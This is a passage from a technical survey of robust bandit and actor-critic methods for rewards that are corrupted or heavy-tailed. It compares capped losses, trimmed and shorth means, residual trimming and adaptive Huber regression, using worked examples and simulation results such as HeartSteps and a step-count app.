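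The rule also stops working when bad records make up more than about a quarter of the data, because the third quartile then comes from a bad record. If two of A's five rewards had been −4.5, the threshold would have been 21.8. Both false rewards would have had a squared error of 10.6, so the critic would have kept them and estimated A at −1.25. Zhu's group tested rates up to 9%, well below that level.

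The point at which the loss flattens seems to matter more than how sharply it flattens. Statisticians also use smoother losses, called redescending losses, which gradually reduce a data point's influence to zero as its error grows. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for estimating how an outcome changes with the dose of a treatment, uses one called the Welsch loss. Replacing it with Tukey's loss moved the average error up or down by less than 0.05 in every test, with up to a quarter of the data contaminated.

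### What the convergence proof guarantees

Zhu and colleagues prove that the alternation stops after a finite number of passes. Neither refitting with fixed weights nor resetting the weights with a fixed fit can raise the objective, and each pass lowers it by at least λ times the squared change in θ. Because the objective cannot fall below zero, the changes in θ must shrink to zero, and from some point on no record crosses the threshold. The problem is then an ordinary ridge regression on a fixed set of records.

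The proof shows only that the set is stable, not that it is the best set or that its records are uncorrupted. Suppose A's rewards again include two false values of −4.5, but ε is set to 12 by hand. The first ridge fit is −1.25 and every squared error is below 12, so the algorithm stops at once with an objective of 31.9. Dropping the two false rewards would give an estimate of 0.375 and a lower objective of 24.2. That solution is also stable, but the algorithm never reaches it because its first fit is already at a worse local minimum.

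Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2019), in *Minimizing a Sum of Clipped Convex Functions*, show that finding the best set is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Trying every subset of one HeartSteps user's 210 records would mean checking about 10⁶³ subsets. Liu and Jiang (2016), in *Minimizing Sum of Truncated Convex Functions and Its Applications*, give an exact algorithm for problems with few unknown weights and an approximate one for the rest. *Global and local approaches for the minimization of a sum* (2025) likewise aims for heuristics that provably reach critical points, where no small change improves the fit to first order, rather than the best fit.

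Barratt and colleagues treat the alternation of Zhu's group as a special case of their heuristic. They start every weight at one half and move it by 0.1 in each pass, and report that this works better in practice than switching between 0 and 1. In their example, 20 points lay near a line of slope 1, but 5 of them had the wrong sign. The heuristic recovered the line in eight passes, while least squares and a Huber fit both tilted towards the false points. They can also bound how far a solution is from the best possible one. In this example, the heuristic reached an objective of 1.147 against a lower bound of 0.533, and a plot of the whole curve showed that it had found the minimum.

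Sun and colleagues study the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad records that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. If the threshold is large compared with the noise in the clean data, the breakdown point of the best capped fit approaches one half, the highest that any regression method of this kind can reach. A single record can push a Huber fit arbitrarily far from the truth if both its features and its reward are extreme. But in their plots for data with outliers in both features and rewards, the capped loss has a second valley, which contains both the least-squares fit and the Huber fit. The algorithm of Zhu's group starts close to the least-squares fit, so it may settle in this second valley.

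Sun and colleagues avoid the second local minimum by running the search from 200 random starting points and keeping the result with the smallest loss. With 50 records, 6 weights and a tenth of the responses shifted by about 50, the median squared error of the estimated weights was 0.18, against 30.7 for least squares and 22.6 for an adaptive Huber fit. On clean data, all three methods had a median error of 0.13. An exact solver gave almost the same answers as the random starts but took about 8 seconds on the 50 records, and its running time grows exponentially with sample size. HeartSteps updates overnight, so it would have time for many random starts, but a news site that refits after every click would not.

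### What the simulations found

Nobody can replay a finished health trial with a different policy, so Zhu's group tested their learners on simulators. The first imitates HeartSteps, with 50 users who each have 210 records, five a day for 42 days. The simulated app sends a message with probability one half. The context consists of the weather and the user's engagement and fatigue with messages. The reward is the step count over the next three hours. It averages 1,500 steps for a rested user without a message, and in an average context a message adds 125. Even without corruption, the noise has a standard deviation of 1,500 steps, so the effect of a message is hard to see in clean data.

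To create outliers, Zhu and colleagues randomly picked a share of each user's records, 4% by default. They added an error to the contexts and rewards of those records, by default five times the average value in the user's data, and replaced the action with a random one to imitate a lost connection. Each learner then derived a policy from the corrupted data. Each policy ran on the simulator for 5,000 decisions, and its score was the average reward over the last 4,000.

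The second simulator, which Zhu and colleagues added in 2018, is a benchmark called the chain walk. A walker moves among four states in a row, with rewards of 0, 100, 100 and 0. The table shows the 2018 paper's scores for the plain actor-critic learner and the version with the capped loss.

| Records with outliers | HeartSteps, plain | HeartSteps, capped | Chain walk, plain | Chain walk, capped |
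|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,578 | 1,578 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| 1% | 1,463 | 1,578 | 31.4 | 50.8 |
| 3% | 1,430 | 1,578 | 35.2 | 51.1 |
| 5% | 1,383 | 1,579 | 41.1 | 49.5 |
| 7% | 1,366 | 1,579 | 38.9 | 46.3 |
| 9% | 1,352 | 1,579 | 38.0 | 41.6 |

On HeartSteps, the plain learner lost 115 steps per decision when 1% of the records contained outliers and 227 when 9% did. The capped learner lost none at any outlier rate, and its results varied less, with a spread of about 13 steps at 9% compared with 46 for the plain learner.

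The 2018 paper tests cleaning the data with a published outlier filter and then learning as usual. At 5% outliers, the plain learner scored 1,383 on HeartSteps, filtering first raised this to 1,442, and the capped learner reached 1,579. On the chain walk, the three scores were 41.1, 44.5 and 49.5. The capped learner probably did better because its loss compares each value with what the model predicts for that context and action, while a filter of this kind compares it with other values in the record. For example, 3,000 steps may be ordinary after a message on a warm afternoon but very unlikely without a message on a cold one.

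The chain-walk results are less favourable to capping. At 9% outliers the capped learner's score falls from 52.2 to 41.6, only 3.6 points ahead of the plain learner's. Oddly, the plain learner did worse with 1% outliers than with 9%. The spreads on these figures are 4 to 6 points, so any single row of the chain-walk columns is weak evidence, but the capped learner's score declines steadily above 3% outliers.

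Mild errors hurt the capped learner more than large ones on the chain walk. With the share of outliers fixed, its score was 45.9 when errors were twice the average value, 49.2 at four times, 50.4 at six times and 48.5 at ten times. One would expect the low score at twice the average if some of the smaller errors fell below the threshold. On HeartSteps, the size of the errors made no difference to the capped learner, but the plain learner's score fell to 1,345 at ten times the average.

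The threshold does not have to be set precisely. Zhu and colleagues varied the multiplier in front of the boxplot formula from 0.1 to 8 on HeartSteps and from 0.2 to 4 on the chain walk. The capped learner outperformed the plain one over a wide range of these values, by an average of 12.6% on HeartSteps and 33.1% on the chain walk.

On clean HeartSteps data, the capped loss lowered one variant's score from 1,574 to 1,550. This variant uses Lei's later version of the actor, which keeps the probability of each action above a floor in most contexts so that the app never becomes fully predictable. With the capped loss, its score rose as outliers were added, reaching 1,571 at 9% outliers. The boxplot rule may explain this, because a few large errors raise the third quartile and the critic then discards fewer uncorrupted records.

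The 2017 paper reports no such loss for the same kind of learner. Its figures for the version with the floor are nearly identical to those the 2018 paper gives for the version without the floor. The two HeartSteps tables therefore appear to report the same experiment under different labels and should count as one piece of evidence.

### The weight in the actor's objective

Zhu's group reuse the critic's 0/1 weights in the actor. The actor averages the critic's predictions over past contexts, and the robust version multiplies each context's term by uᵢ, so a record with weight 0 in the critic also contributes nothing to the actor's average. The 2017 paper applies the weights to the actor's penalty as well.

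The actor may not need the second weight. A false reward reaches the actor only through the critic's estimates, and the critic has already excluded the outlier from those. The second weight therefore removes only the context, such as the fact that the morning was cold and the user was tired, which is still correct when the band records a false step count. Removing the context makes sense if it is itself wrong, and in the simulations by Zhu's group the errors affected the contexts too.

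When only the reward is wrong, removing the context as well can bias the policy. Suppose a message helps by 0.4 on mild days and hurts by 0.6 on cold ones, the actor uses a single weight in all weather, and the log contains six mild days and four cold ones. The gains and losses balance, so the actor sends with probability one half. If the band fails on two of the cold days because the user walks slowly in a thick coat, the critic rightly drops both readings. The actor then averages over six mild days and two cold ones, and with the penalty of 0.05φ² from the earlier example it sends with a probability of 57%. This bias comes from the missing days, since the critic's estimates are correct throughout. It will recur wherever sensor faults cluster in particular contexts, as they do at slow walking speeds.

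Neither paper tests the actor's weight on its own. The closest comparison is with capped LinUCB, which has no actor and so uses the weights only in the critic. On HeartSteps it scored 1,579 at every outlier rate, the same as the capped actor-critic learner. On the chain walk, averaged over all rates, the capped loss raised LinUCB by 9.6 points, from 34.3 to 43.9, and the actor-critic learner by 9.1, from 39.5 to 48.6. If the actor's weight helped much, the actor-critic learner should have gained more. The capped critic appears to supply most or all of the benefit, so a designer who expects false rewards but correct contexts could leave out the actor's weight. Other methods for making the policy update robust come from multi-step reinforcement learning.

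### From recorded data to live learning

Each learner in these experiments received a finished log of actions chosen by coin flip. Both actions appear about equally often in such a log, whatever the critic estimates, so a false reward cannot make the learner stop trying a good action. The simulations therefore show that the capped loss repairs an estimate made from about 200 records, but not that it protects a learner that chooses its own actions as it learns. Neither paper proves a regret bound.

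Outliers are hardest to detect in the early rounds. Suppose the learner has tried A and B twice each, B has returned 0.3 both times, and A has returned 0.5 and a false reward of −4.5. The boxplot threshold on the pooled squared errors is about 12.5, and the false reward's squared error is 10.0, so the critic keeps it. A's estimate is then −1.33, and an optimistic learner with β = 1 moves to B. The learner collects B's rewards while the log is still too short to expose the outlier.

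The ridge penalty can also make a good new action's uncorrupted rewards look like outliers, because it pulls the first estimates of the action's value towards zero. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner first tries an action worth 2 after hundreds of rounds with other actions, whose rewards have a noise of 0.1. The critic discards the new action's first ten rewards as outliers and estimates its value at zero until the eleventh arrives. The penalty of 0.001 that Zhu's group use makes this effect negligible, but λ = 1 is a common choice in linear bandits.

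The regret proofs for optimistic learners need a confidence width β that holds for an estimate computed from all the rewards. Once the critic selects records based on their rewards, the errors in the remaining records may no longer average zero, so the standard argument fails.

### Later bandits that discard or discount by residual

*Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) comes closest to a capped critic with a regret bound. Its algorithm, RUCB-Lin, follows OFUL but replaces ridge regression with TORRENT, a robust method that fits the data, drops a set share of the records with the largest errors, and fits again. According to *Linear Bandits with Total Variation Contamination* (Trella, 2023), the learner then uses the TORRENT fit to decide which records look clean, runs ordinary least squares on those, and centres its confidence set on the result. The adversary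 may see everything, including the chosen action and the true reward, but can corrupt at most a share η of the rewards at any point in time, and all rewards must lie within a known range.

The regret bound has one term that grows more slowly than T and another proportional to ηT. If the adversary keeps corrupting 5% of the rewards, the bound allows a constant regret per round. Part of this regret is unavoidable, and for a fixed share of corrupted rounds there are also formal limits on what any convex loss can achieve.

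A method that drops a fixed share of the data needs to know what share is corrupted. *Globally-convergent Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Regression Problems* (Mukhoty, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2020) tested RUCB-Lin with 10, 15 and 20% of the rewards corrupted, setting its assumed share to 15% each time. RUCB-Lin performed about as well as the paper's own method at 15% corruption and worse at 10% and 20%. The boxplot rule avoids this particular weakness because it computes its threshold from the data.

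Their own method, STIR, repeatedly refits the model, weighting each record by one divided by the size of its error, up to a ceiling. The record weights never reach zero, so this is closer to a Huber loss than to a cap, but it shares the repeated refitting and the danger of a bad start. Mukhoty and colleagues describe an adversary whose false rewards all agree with one invented set of model weights. If the refitting begins near those model weights, the false records have tiny errors and receive large record weights, while the uncorrupted ones look like outliers, and the fit stays there. STIR therefore begins with a low ceiling, so that no record can dominate and the uncorrupted majority pulls the fit toward the true model weights, and raises the ceiling in stages. They prove that the fit then approaches the true model weights from any starting point, given a suitable initial ceiling. For normally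 distributed features, the proof allows up to about 19% of rewards to be corrupted when the others are exact, and about 8% when they are noisy.

The capped critic has no protection against false records that are consistent with one another, so the staged ceiling would be a natural addition. But a limit that Mukhoty and colleagues found in their regression tests would apply to both. Once the ordinary noise was large enough, STIR and TORRENT could no longer separate good records from bad, and plain least squares did better than either.

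They built STIR into an optimistic bandit algorithm, WUCB-Lin, and left a regret bound for it to future work. The radius of its confidence set contains the term α₀BT, where α₀ bounds the share of corrupted rewards, B bounds their size, and T is the number of rounds. Because this term grows in proportion to T, a regret bound that relied on it directly would be hard to make useful.

Another approach does not use residuals. *Efficient Algorithms for Generalized Linear Bandits with Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2023) sets a reward to zero if its size, multiplied by the action's confidence width, exceeds a limit fixed in advance. This rule depends on the reward and the features but not on the current fit, so the method does not alternate between fitting and discarding, and a bad starting fit cannot lead it to a poor local minimum. However, because the rule ignores the model's prediction, it cannot catch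 a false reward of 0 from a band left on a table, however many steps the critic predicted.

Tani and Futami review corruption-robust linear bandit algorithms that have regret bounds. These take a different approach, either eliminating actions or modifying OFUL. The elimination methods need a fixed, finite set of actions, so they don't carry over directly to problems where the context changes the available actions every round.

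## Trimmed means and why contexts make trimming hard

The capped critic measures each reward's distance from a fitted model, so a bad first fit can make it discard the wrong records. A trimmed mean needs no model. It sorts all the rewards recorded for one action, drops a share α from each end and averages the rest. Niss and Tewari use it in an optimistic bandit without contexts and prove a regret bound, which the capped critic lacks.

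In the five-reward example, action A has a true mean of 0.5 and returned 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and −4.5. Dropping one value from each end removes the −4.5 and the uncorrupted 0.6, and the remaining three average 0.467. Action B's trimmed mean is 0.3, so the learner ranks the two correctly.

Niss and Tewari also study the shorth mean, which averages the rewards inside the shortest interval that holds a share 1 − α of them. It discards half as much data as trimming α from each end. The table shows each estimate for A with one false reward and with two. In the second case, A's rewards are 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, −4.5 and −4.5.

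| Estimate of A | One false reward | Two false rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0.467 | −1.2 |
| Shorth mean, keeping four values | 0.5 | −2.03 |
| Two values off each end (the median) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shorth mean, keeping three values | 0.467 or 0.533 | 0.5 |

With two false rewards, trimming one value from each end leaves a −4.5 in the average, and the learner wrongly prefers B. The shorth mean that keeps four values does worse than the plain average because the two false rewards are identical, so the shortest interval contains both of them and excludes the honest 0.6. Both estimates recover if the learner assumes 40% contamination, but it must choose α before it knows how many rewards are false.

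### The two terms of the error bound

Suppose an action's honest rewards are sub-Gaussian with mean μ and scale σ, and an adversary has replaced at most a share α of them. Niss and Tewari prove that in round t, with probability at least 1 − 4/t², the trimmed mean of n rewards differs from μ by at most

σ/(1 − 2α) · (√(4 ln t / n) + 4α√(6 ln t))

The term with n accounts for ordinary noise and shrinks as data accumulate, while the term with 4α accounts for contamination and does not depend on n. With σ = 1, t = 1,000 and α = 10%, raising n from 100 to 1,000 reduces the noise term from 0.66 to 0.21 but leaves the contamination term at 3.22.

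More data cannot remove the contamination term because some false rewards survive the trimming. Trimming always removes a false reward larger than every honest one, but one just inside the honest range can stay. Honest rewards are also lost, because the adversary overwrites some and trimming removes others. The proof allows for up to 4αn such rewards and treats each as being as large as the most extreme honest reward, which is why the term is so large. If honest rewards follow a bell curve and the sample is large, the worst an adversary can do with 10% of the rewards is replace the highest tenth with very low values, which moves the trimmed mean by only 0.35σ.

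Some error of this kind is unavoidable. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) shows that no estimator can beat the trimmed mean on either term by more than a constant factor, even when the uncorrupted rewards have infinite variance. If the variance is only known to be finite, the contamination term is proportional to √η, so reducing the contamination rate to a quarter of its value only halves that term. The method needs η as an input and trims more than that share from each end. For 50 rewards, 10% contamination and 95% confidence, it removes ten values from each end. With only ten rewards, it would have to remove six from each end, which is impossible, so the guarantee does not cover the first few tries of an action.

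### What the bound gives a bandit

Niss and Tewari's algorithm, crUCB (contamination-robust UCB), chooses the action with the highest trimmed or shorth mean plus σ/(1 − 2α)·√(4 ln t / n). The contamination term is the same for every action, so adding it would not change the ranking. With the trimmed mean, regret is at most 8σ√(KT ln T), plus 15 times the sum of the actions' gaps, if

α ≤ Δ / (4(Δ + 4σ√(6 ln T)))

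where Δ is the gap between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions. The contamination must therefore be small compared with the gap.

For clicks, no algorithm can avoid this kind of condition. Suppose one headline draws clicks 4% of the time and another 2%. An adversary who turns 2% of the second headline's rewards into clicks makes the two look identical, however much data the learner collects. Even if all the data are uncorrupted, trimming with α = 5% removes every click from both headlines and estimates both click rates as zero. With α = 15%, it would also discard the genuine 3,000-step walks that follow one message in ten.

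For larger α, up to 25%, Niss and Tewari prove a bound with an extra term proportional to αT/(1 − 4α). This term can make the bound too large to be useful. In their simulated problem with α = 5%, the term is about 8 per round, while a wrong action reduces the reward by only 1.

### Simulations beyond the proven limits

Niss and Tewari designed their simulations to resemble a classroom experiment in which students rate explanations. The simulations have five actions and 1,000 rounds, and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10. The best action averages 9 and the other four average 8. In each round the adversary corrupts the reward with probability 5% or 10%, making the best action look worse and the others better. The algorithm sets α to that probability, and each result is an average over ten runs.

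These settings violate the proof's conditions. For this problem, the regret bound holds only if contamination is below 1%. The false rewards also arrive at random, so the fraction of an action's rewards that are false often exceeds α. If each reward has a 10% chance of being false, an action with ten rewards has at least two false ones 26% of the time.

Both versions of crUCB were still only slightly affected. EXP3, EXP3++ and Tsallis-INF all did worse than the UCB algorithms, even on clean data. EXP3 is designed for adversarial rewards, and the other two for both random and adversarial rewards. Tsallis-INF, the best of the three, got worse as contamination rose. An earlier robust UCB by Kapoor and colleagues, which uses the median, performed about as well as crUCB, but its guarantee covers only normally distributed rewards and bounded corruption. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under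 Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (2020) also proposes median-based algorithms, for false rewards of any size that arrive with a fixed probability.

Setting α too high or slightly too low made little difference to crUCB, as did assuming a little contamination when there was none. The noise scale σ mattered more. Setting it too high made the learner explore too much, while setting it too low often improved results.

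All the algorithms did badly when the adversary placed the false rewards at the start. EXP3++ and Tsallis-INF partly recovered, but Niss and Tewari leave this attack as an open problem for short experiments. If most of an action's first few rewards are false, neither estimate can distinguish the true rewards from the false ones.

A smaller flaw is how the original algorithm handles an action with only one observed reward. Trimming leaves nothing to average, so the algorithm estimates the action's mean reward as zero. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* therefore uses a modified version as a baseline.

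### A cold day looks like an outlier

A trimmed mean assumes that the honest rewards are repeated draws of one quantity. This holds for each action when there are no contexts, but when there are, an unusual reward may be a normal result of an unusual context.

Suppose the walking app has sent 20 messages. Eighteen went out on mild days and led to about 2,000 steps each, and two went out on cold days and led to about 300. People walk 600 steps on cold days without a message, so the app should not send one. If it trims 10% from each end before fitting its regression, it removes both cold days. The regression then has no data on cold-day messages and predicts about 2,000 steps for them, so the app keeps sending them. It also trims the low rewards that follow, as long as cold-day messages make up no more than a tenth of the record.

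Trimming can also miss real errors. If a faulty band records 2,000 steps on a cold day when the wearer took 300, the false value looks normal among the mild-day rewards.

A lemma in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) bounds the error of a trimmed mean when the uncorrupted values have different true averages, all within a distance D of the target. If 2 of 20 values are corrupted and the method trims two from each end, the bound includes 1.5D in addition to the noise. Trimming rewards from different contexts is therefore safe only when context affects rewards less than the choice of action does.

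### Trimming by residual

One solution is to trim records by their regression errors, since the regression already accounts for context. Least trimmed squares, as defined in *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017), discards a fixed number of records with the largest errors and fits the rest by least squares. The capped loss instead discards records whose errors exceed a threshold, so the number it drops varies. Finding the best set of records to keep is hard for both methods.

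*Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) analyses TORRENT, the fast refitting method that Kapoor and colleagues later used in their linear bandit. TORRENT drops a share β of the records in each pass. It recovers the true weights exactly if β is at least the contamination rate, the honest rewards contain no noise, and the features are sufficiently well spread. The last condition requires that, in every direction of feature space, any set containing a share β of the records carries less than about 41% of the information in the least informative set containing a share 1 − β.

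For normally distributed features, they prove that this holds for β below 1/65 (about 1.5%). In their experiments, TORRENT worked even with 40% of the rewards corrupted. No method can guarantee recovery once half the rewards are corrupted, because an adversary can choose a second set of weights and make the corrupted rewards fit it perfectly.

The condition on the features fails for the cold days. The other eighteen records contain no information about cold weather, so a set holding 90% of the data can be useless for estimating the cold-day weight. The method still works on honest data, because a regression with a cold-day feature fits the two cold-day rewards well. But in a context this rare, one false record is half of the data. The fitted cold-day value then lies halfway between the two rewards, so both errors are equally large and the method cannot tell which record to drop.

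A bandit also creates rare cases by itself, because it collects few records of the actions it has stopped choosing.

Another approach trims parts of records. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2019) fits the regression in small steps and, for each feature, takes a trimmed mean of the records' contributions to the step. Its error bound again has one term that shrinks with more data and another proportional to the contamination rate.

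### Grouping rewards that share an action and a context

A learner can also compute a separate trimmed mean for each action in each context. This assumes few contexts and many rewards in each. With 210 records, two actions and three kinds of weather, each group has about 35 rewards. If the app also distinguishes three levels of engagement and three of fatigue, there are 54 groups with about four rewards each, and trimming one value from each end removes about half the rewards.

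Some linear bandit algorithms create groups by repeating the same choice. *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2018) does this for uncorrupted rewards with heavy tails. Its algorithm, MENU, uses a median of means, which averages the data in groups and takes the median of the group results. MENU plays each chosen action ⌈24 ln(eT/δ)⌉ times in a row, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. It then fits one regression to the first reward of every block, another to the second, and so on, and uses the fit whose median distance to the others is smallest. When the noise has finite variance, MENU's regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(3/4) for an earlier median-of-means method.

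With 10,000 rounds and δ = 5%, MENU plays each chosen action 317 times in a row, so it makes only 31 separate choices. A health app cannot hold its context fixed for that long, because the weather and the day of the week change. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) makes the same objection to a corruption-robust method that must repeatedly play a fixed set of features. *Nearly Optimal Regret for Stochastic Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs* (2020) applies the median of means when features change between rounds. Its method builds a separate estimate for each action's current features and uses a second algorithm to keep the rewards in each estimate independent.

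A median of means also tolerates extreme but genuine rewards better than a constant fraction of false ones. In the example, MENU fits 317 regressions to 31 rewards each. If 5% of all rewards are false at random, about 80% of the regressions include at least one false reward, so large false rewards would distort most of the fits and their median.

Taking medians first works better. The method in *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) plays an action repeatedly, takes the median of each small group of rewards and averages the medians. With 100 plays, it might use ten groups of ten, and a group's median stays near the honest rewards unless about half of the group's rewards are false. It handles noise so heavy-tailed that its mean does not exist, but it too needs to repeat the action. The method in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026)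 collects samples in batches so that it can use trimmed means in multi-step learning.

### Trimming across related tasks

Xu and Bastani (2021), in *Multitask Learning and Bandits via Robust Statistics*, trim fitted weights instead of rewards. They consider many learners with similar problems, such as hospitals that each predict which patients will develop diabetes. They assume that all the learners share the same weights except on a few features. Data from 13 hospitals support this assumption, since no hospital differed from the shared model on more than 8 of 77 features.

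The method works in three steps:

1. Each hospital fits its own least-squares regression.
2. For each feature, the method takes a trimmed mean of the 13 weights.
3. Each hospital refits its own data, with a penalty on every departure from the shared weights. The penalty sets most departures to zero.

If only a few hospitals have an unusual weight for a feature, trimming removes those weights. If many do, the trimmed mean may be wrong, but this can happen for only a few features because each hospital differs on only a few, and the third step corrects them. With a plain average, every hospital's differences would affect the shared weights, and the third step would have many features to correct.

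In offline tests, the method improved on separate regressions by 3.7% at a hospital with 301 patients and by 8% at one with 246. Xu and Bastani also built it into a contextual bandit. Its regret bound for one hospital grows with d(s + d/N), where s is the number of features on which a hospital may differ and N is the number of hospitals. The bound for a learner that uses only that hospital's data grows with d². With d = 77, s = 8 and N = 13, the first bound is smaller by a factor of about 5.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a replay of the hospital data, the bandit matched the best linear rule after about 150 patients at one hospital and 75 at another, while the other learners remained worse throughout.

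The trimming requires the hospitals' estimates to be independent, so the bandit updates only at the end of each batch, and the batches double in length. The method also requires any action that is best for some patients at one hospital to be best for some patients at a fixed share of the others. Otherwise, too few hospitals would have enough data on that action.

Xu and Bastani designed the method for real differences between hospitals rather than corrupted data, and its first step uses ordinary least squares regressions. If every user's wristband fails in 5% of rounds, every regression is wrong, probably in the same direction, and trimming across users does not help. The method should do better when a few users produce almost nothing but noise, because their weights will often be extreme and get trimmed.

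*Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (2022) bounds regret in a similar case, where M learners face the same problem and a share q of them send false information. Each honest learner's regret is of order (q + 1/√M)√(dT), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better. With 100 learners, the factor in brackets is 0.10 if all are honest and 0.15 if 5 are dishonest. The bound assumes the honest learners all have the same weights, so it doesn't cover people who respond differently to the same message.

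## Huber losses for extreme but honest rewards

Capping and trimming can discard genuine records, such as the 3,000-step walk that follows one message in ten. The Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, keeps every record but limits how much any one can affect the fit. This suits heavy-tailed noise, where the extreme rewards are genuine and the learner needs them to estimate the average.

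### A pull that stops growing

For a prediction error x and a threshold τ, the Huber loss is

f(x) = x²/2 if |x| ≤ τ, and f(x) = τ|x| − τ²/2 if |x| > τ

Each record influences the fit in proportion to the slope of its loss. For the Huber loss, the slope equals the error x while x is within the threshold τ, and stays at τ or −τ beyond it. Under squared error, a record's influence grows without limit as its error grows, while under the capped loss it drops to zero once the loss reaches its cap.

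The critic minimises the sum of these losses plus the ridge penalty, here written as λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. In the five-reward example, with τ = 0.5 and λ = 1, action A's four honest rewards contribute 2.0 − 4θ to the negative derivative of this total with respect to the estimate θ. The false reward of −4.5 contributes −0.5, and the penalty contributes −θ. These terms sum to zero at θ = 0.30, compared with estimates of −0.417 from ridge regression and 0.40 from the capped loss.

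The false reward still lowers the estimate, but its size no longer matters, and −450 would have the same effect as −4.5. Action B's estimate is 0.25, so an optimistic learner keeps choosing A. The ranking depends on the threshold:

| Threshold τ | Estimate of A | Estimate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.42 | 0.25 |

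A ranks first for thresholds between about 0.08 and 0.75. Above that range, the false reward has too much influence. Below it, all the rewards have so little influence that the penalty shrinks A's estimate towards zero.

The Huber objective is convex, so it has a single minimum and the fit does not depend on where the search starts. However, false rewards always keep some influence. With two false rewards of −4.5 among A's five, the Huber estimate at τ = 0.5 falls to 0.125, and the learner wrongly prefers B. A false reward's pull on the fit is τ multiplied by the record's features, so it is bounded only if the features are.

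Some methods use the pseudo-Huber loss, τ²(√(1 + (x/τ)²) − 1), which changes gradually from quadratic to linear instead of switching at τ. Like the Huber loss, it has a slope that stays between −τ and τ. In the example, it gives A an estimate of 0.28.

### Why the threshold has to grow

A fixed Huber threshold biases the estimate when honest noise is skewed, and collecting more data does not remove the bias. Symmetric noise causes no lasting bias, because the loss reduces the influence of high and low rewards equally.

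In the walking example, where nine messages in ten lead to no steps, sending averages 300 steps and silence yields 200. With plenty of data, the Huber estimate for messages settles where the pull of the rare walks balances the pull of the zeros:

0.1 · min(3,000 − θ, τ) = 0.9 · θ

With τ = 500 steps, θ is 56, and the learner wrongly stops sending messages. It ranks the two actions correctly only if τ exceeds 1,800, and the bias disappears only when τ reaches 2,700.

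Suppose the noise ξ has scale ν, in the sense that the average of |ξ|^(1+ε) is at most ν^(1+ε). The bias from clipping at threshold τ is then at most ν^(1+ε)/τ^ε. Halving this bound requires doubling the threshold when ε = 1, but multiplying it by about 5.7 when ε = 0.4. If the threshold were very high from the start, a single early reward could throw the estimate far off, so adaptive Huber regression raises the threshold as data accumulate.

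Its bandit version divides each error by a scale σₜ and compares the result with

τₜ = τ₀ · (√(1 + wₜ²) / wₜ) · t^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε)))

where wₜ is the confidence width of the chosen action after dividing its features by σₜ, and τ₀ is a constant that depends on d, T and the allowed probability of failure. An observation moves the estimate a long way when the learner knows little about the action, so a wide action gets a low threshold. The factor with wₜ makes the largest possible shift, measured in the norm defined by Vₜ, the same for a new action as for a familiar one.

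If data arrive evenly, wₜ shrinks as 1/√t and the threshold grows as t^(1/(1+ε)), which is √t when ε = 1. In the walking example, the noise after a message has a standard deviation of 900 steps. With τ₀ = 1 and n earlier messages, the threshold is roughly 900√n steps, so it reaches 1,800 after about four messages and 2,700 after about nine.

### From refitting to a single step

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi started the study of heavy-tailed bandits in 2013, without contexts. Medina and Yang extended it to linear rewards in 2016, using truncation and medians of means. A median of means, as in MENU, requires repeating the same action. Truncation, which cuts off large rewards, needs a limit on the average size of the rewards, not just of the noise. If every reward is close to 5,000 steps, that limit is large, and so is the regret bound, even when the noise is tiny.

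The Huber loss acts on prediction errors and avoids both problems. Sun, Zhou and Fan developed adaptive Huber regression in 2020 for independent records, and Li and Sun brought it to linear bandits in 2023 for noise with finite variance. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, then required only a finite moment of order 1 + ε. Their algorithm, HEAVY-OFUL, is an optimistic learner with a regret bound, up to logarithmic factors, of

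d · T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) · (√(Σ νₜ²) + 1)

where νₜ is the noise scale in round t. The bound shrinks when the noise does. With ε = 1 and no noise at all, only a term of order d remains.

HEAVY-OFUL is slow because the Huber fit has no closed-form solution. The learner has to keep every record and pass over all of them repeatedly in each round, so the computation in round t is proportional to t log T. Over 18,000 rounds, even one pass per round would mean 162 million record reads.

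Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits*, replaced the refit with one small step per round. Their algorithm, Hvt-UCB, uses online mirror descent, a general method that moves the current estimate a short way in the direction that reduces the newest loss. Here the step is

θ̂ₜ₊₁ = θ̂ₜ + Vₜ⁻¹ (xₜ/σₜ) · clip((rₜ − xₜᵀθ̂ₜ)/σₜ)

where "clip" replaces any value beyond τₜ or −τₜ with that limit. If the result lies outside the allowed range of weights, the algorithm moves it to the nearest allowed point. The matrix is Vₜ = λI + (1/α) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ/σᵢ², with a constant α that controls the size of the steps. With α = 1, σₜ = 1 and no clipping, the steps reproduce ridge regression exactly.

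With clipping, the result depends on the order of the data. For A's five rewards, with a fixed τ = 0.5, σₜ = 1 and α = 1, the final estimate is 0.317 if the false reward comes last, close to the full Huber fit of 0.30. If the false reward comes first, the final estimate is 0.198, which is below B's estimate of 0.25. The algorithm clips each error using its current estimate and does not redo the clipping later, so after a bad start, errors in honest rewards may also exceed the threshold. Hvt-UCB limits this by making σₜ large enough that the current estimate's error is at most half the threshold. Its regret bound has the same order as HEAVY-OFUL's.

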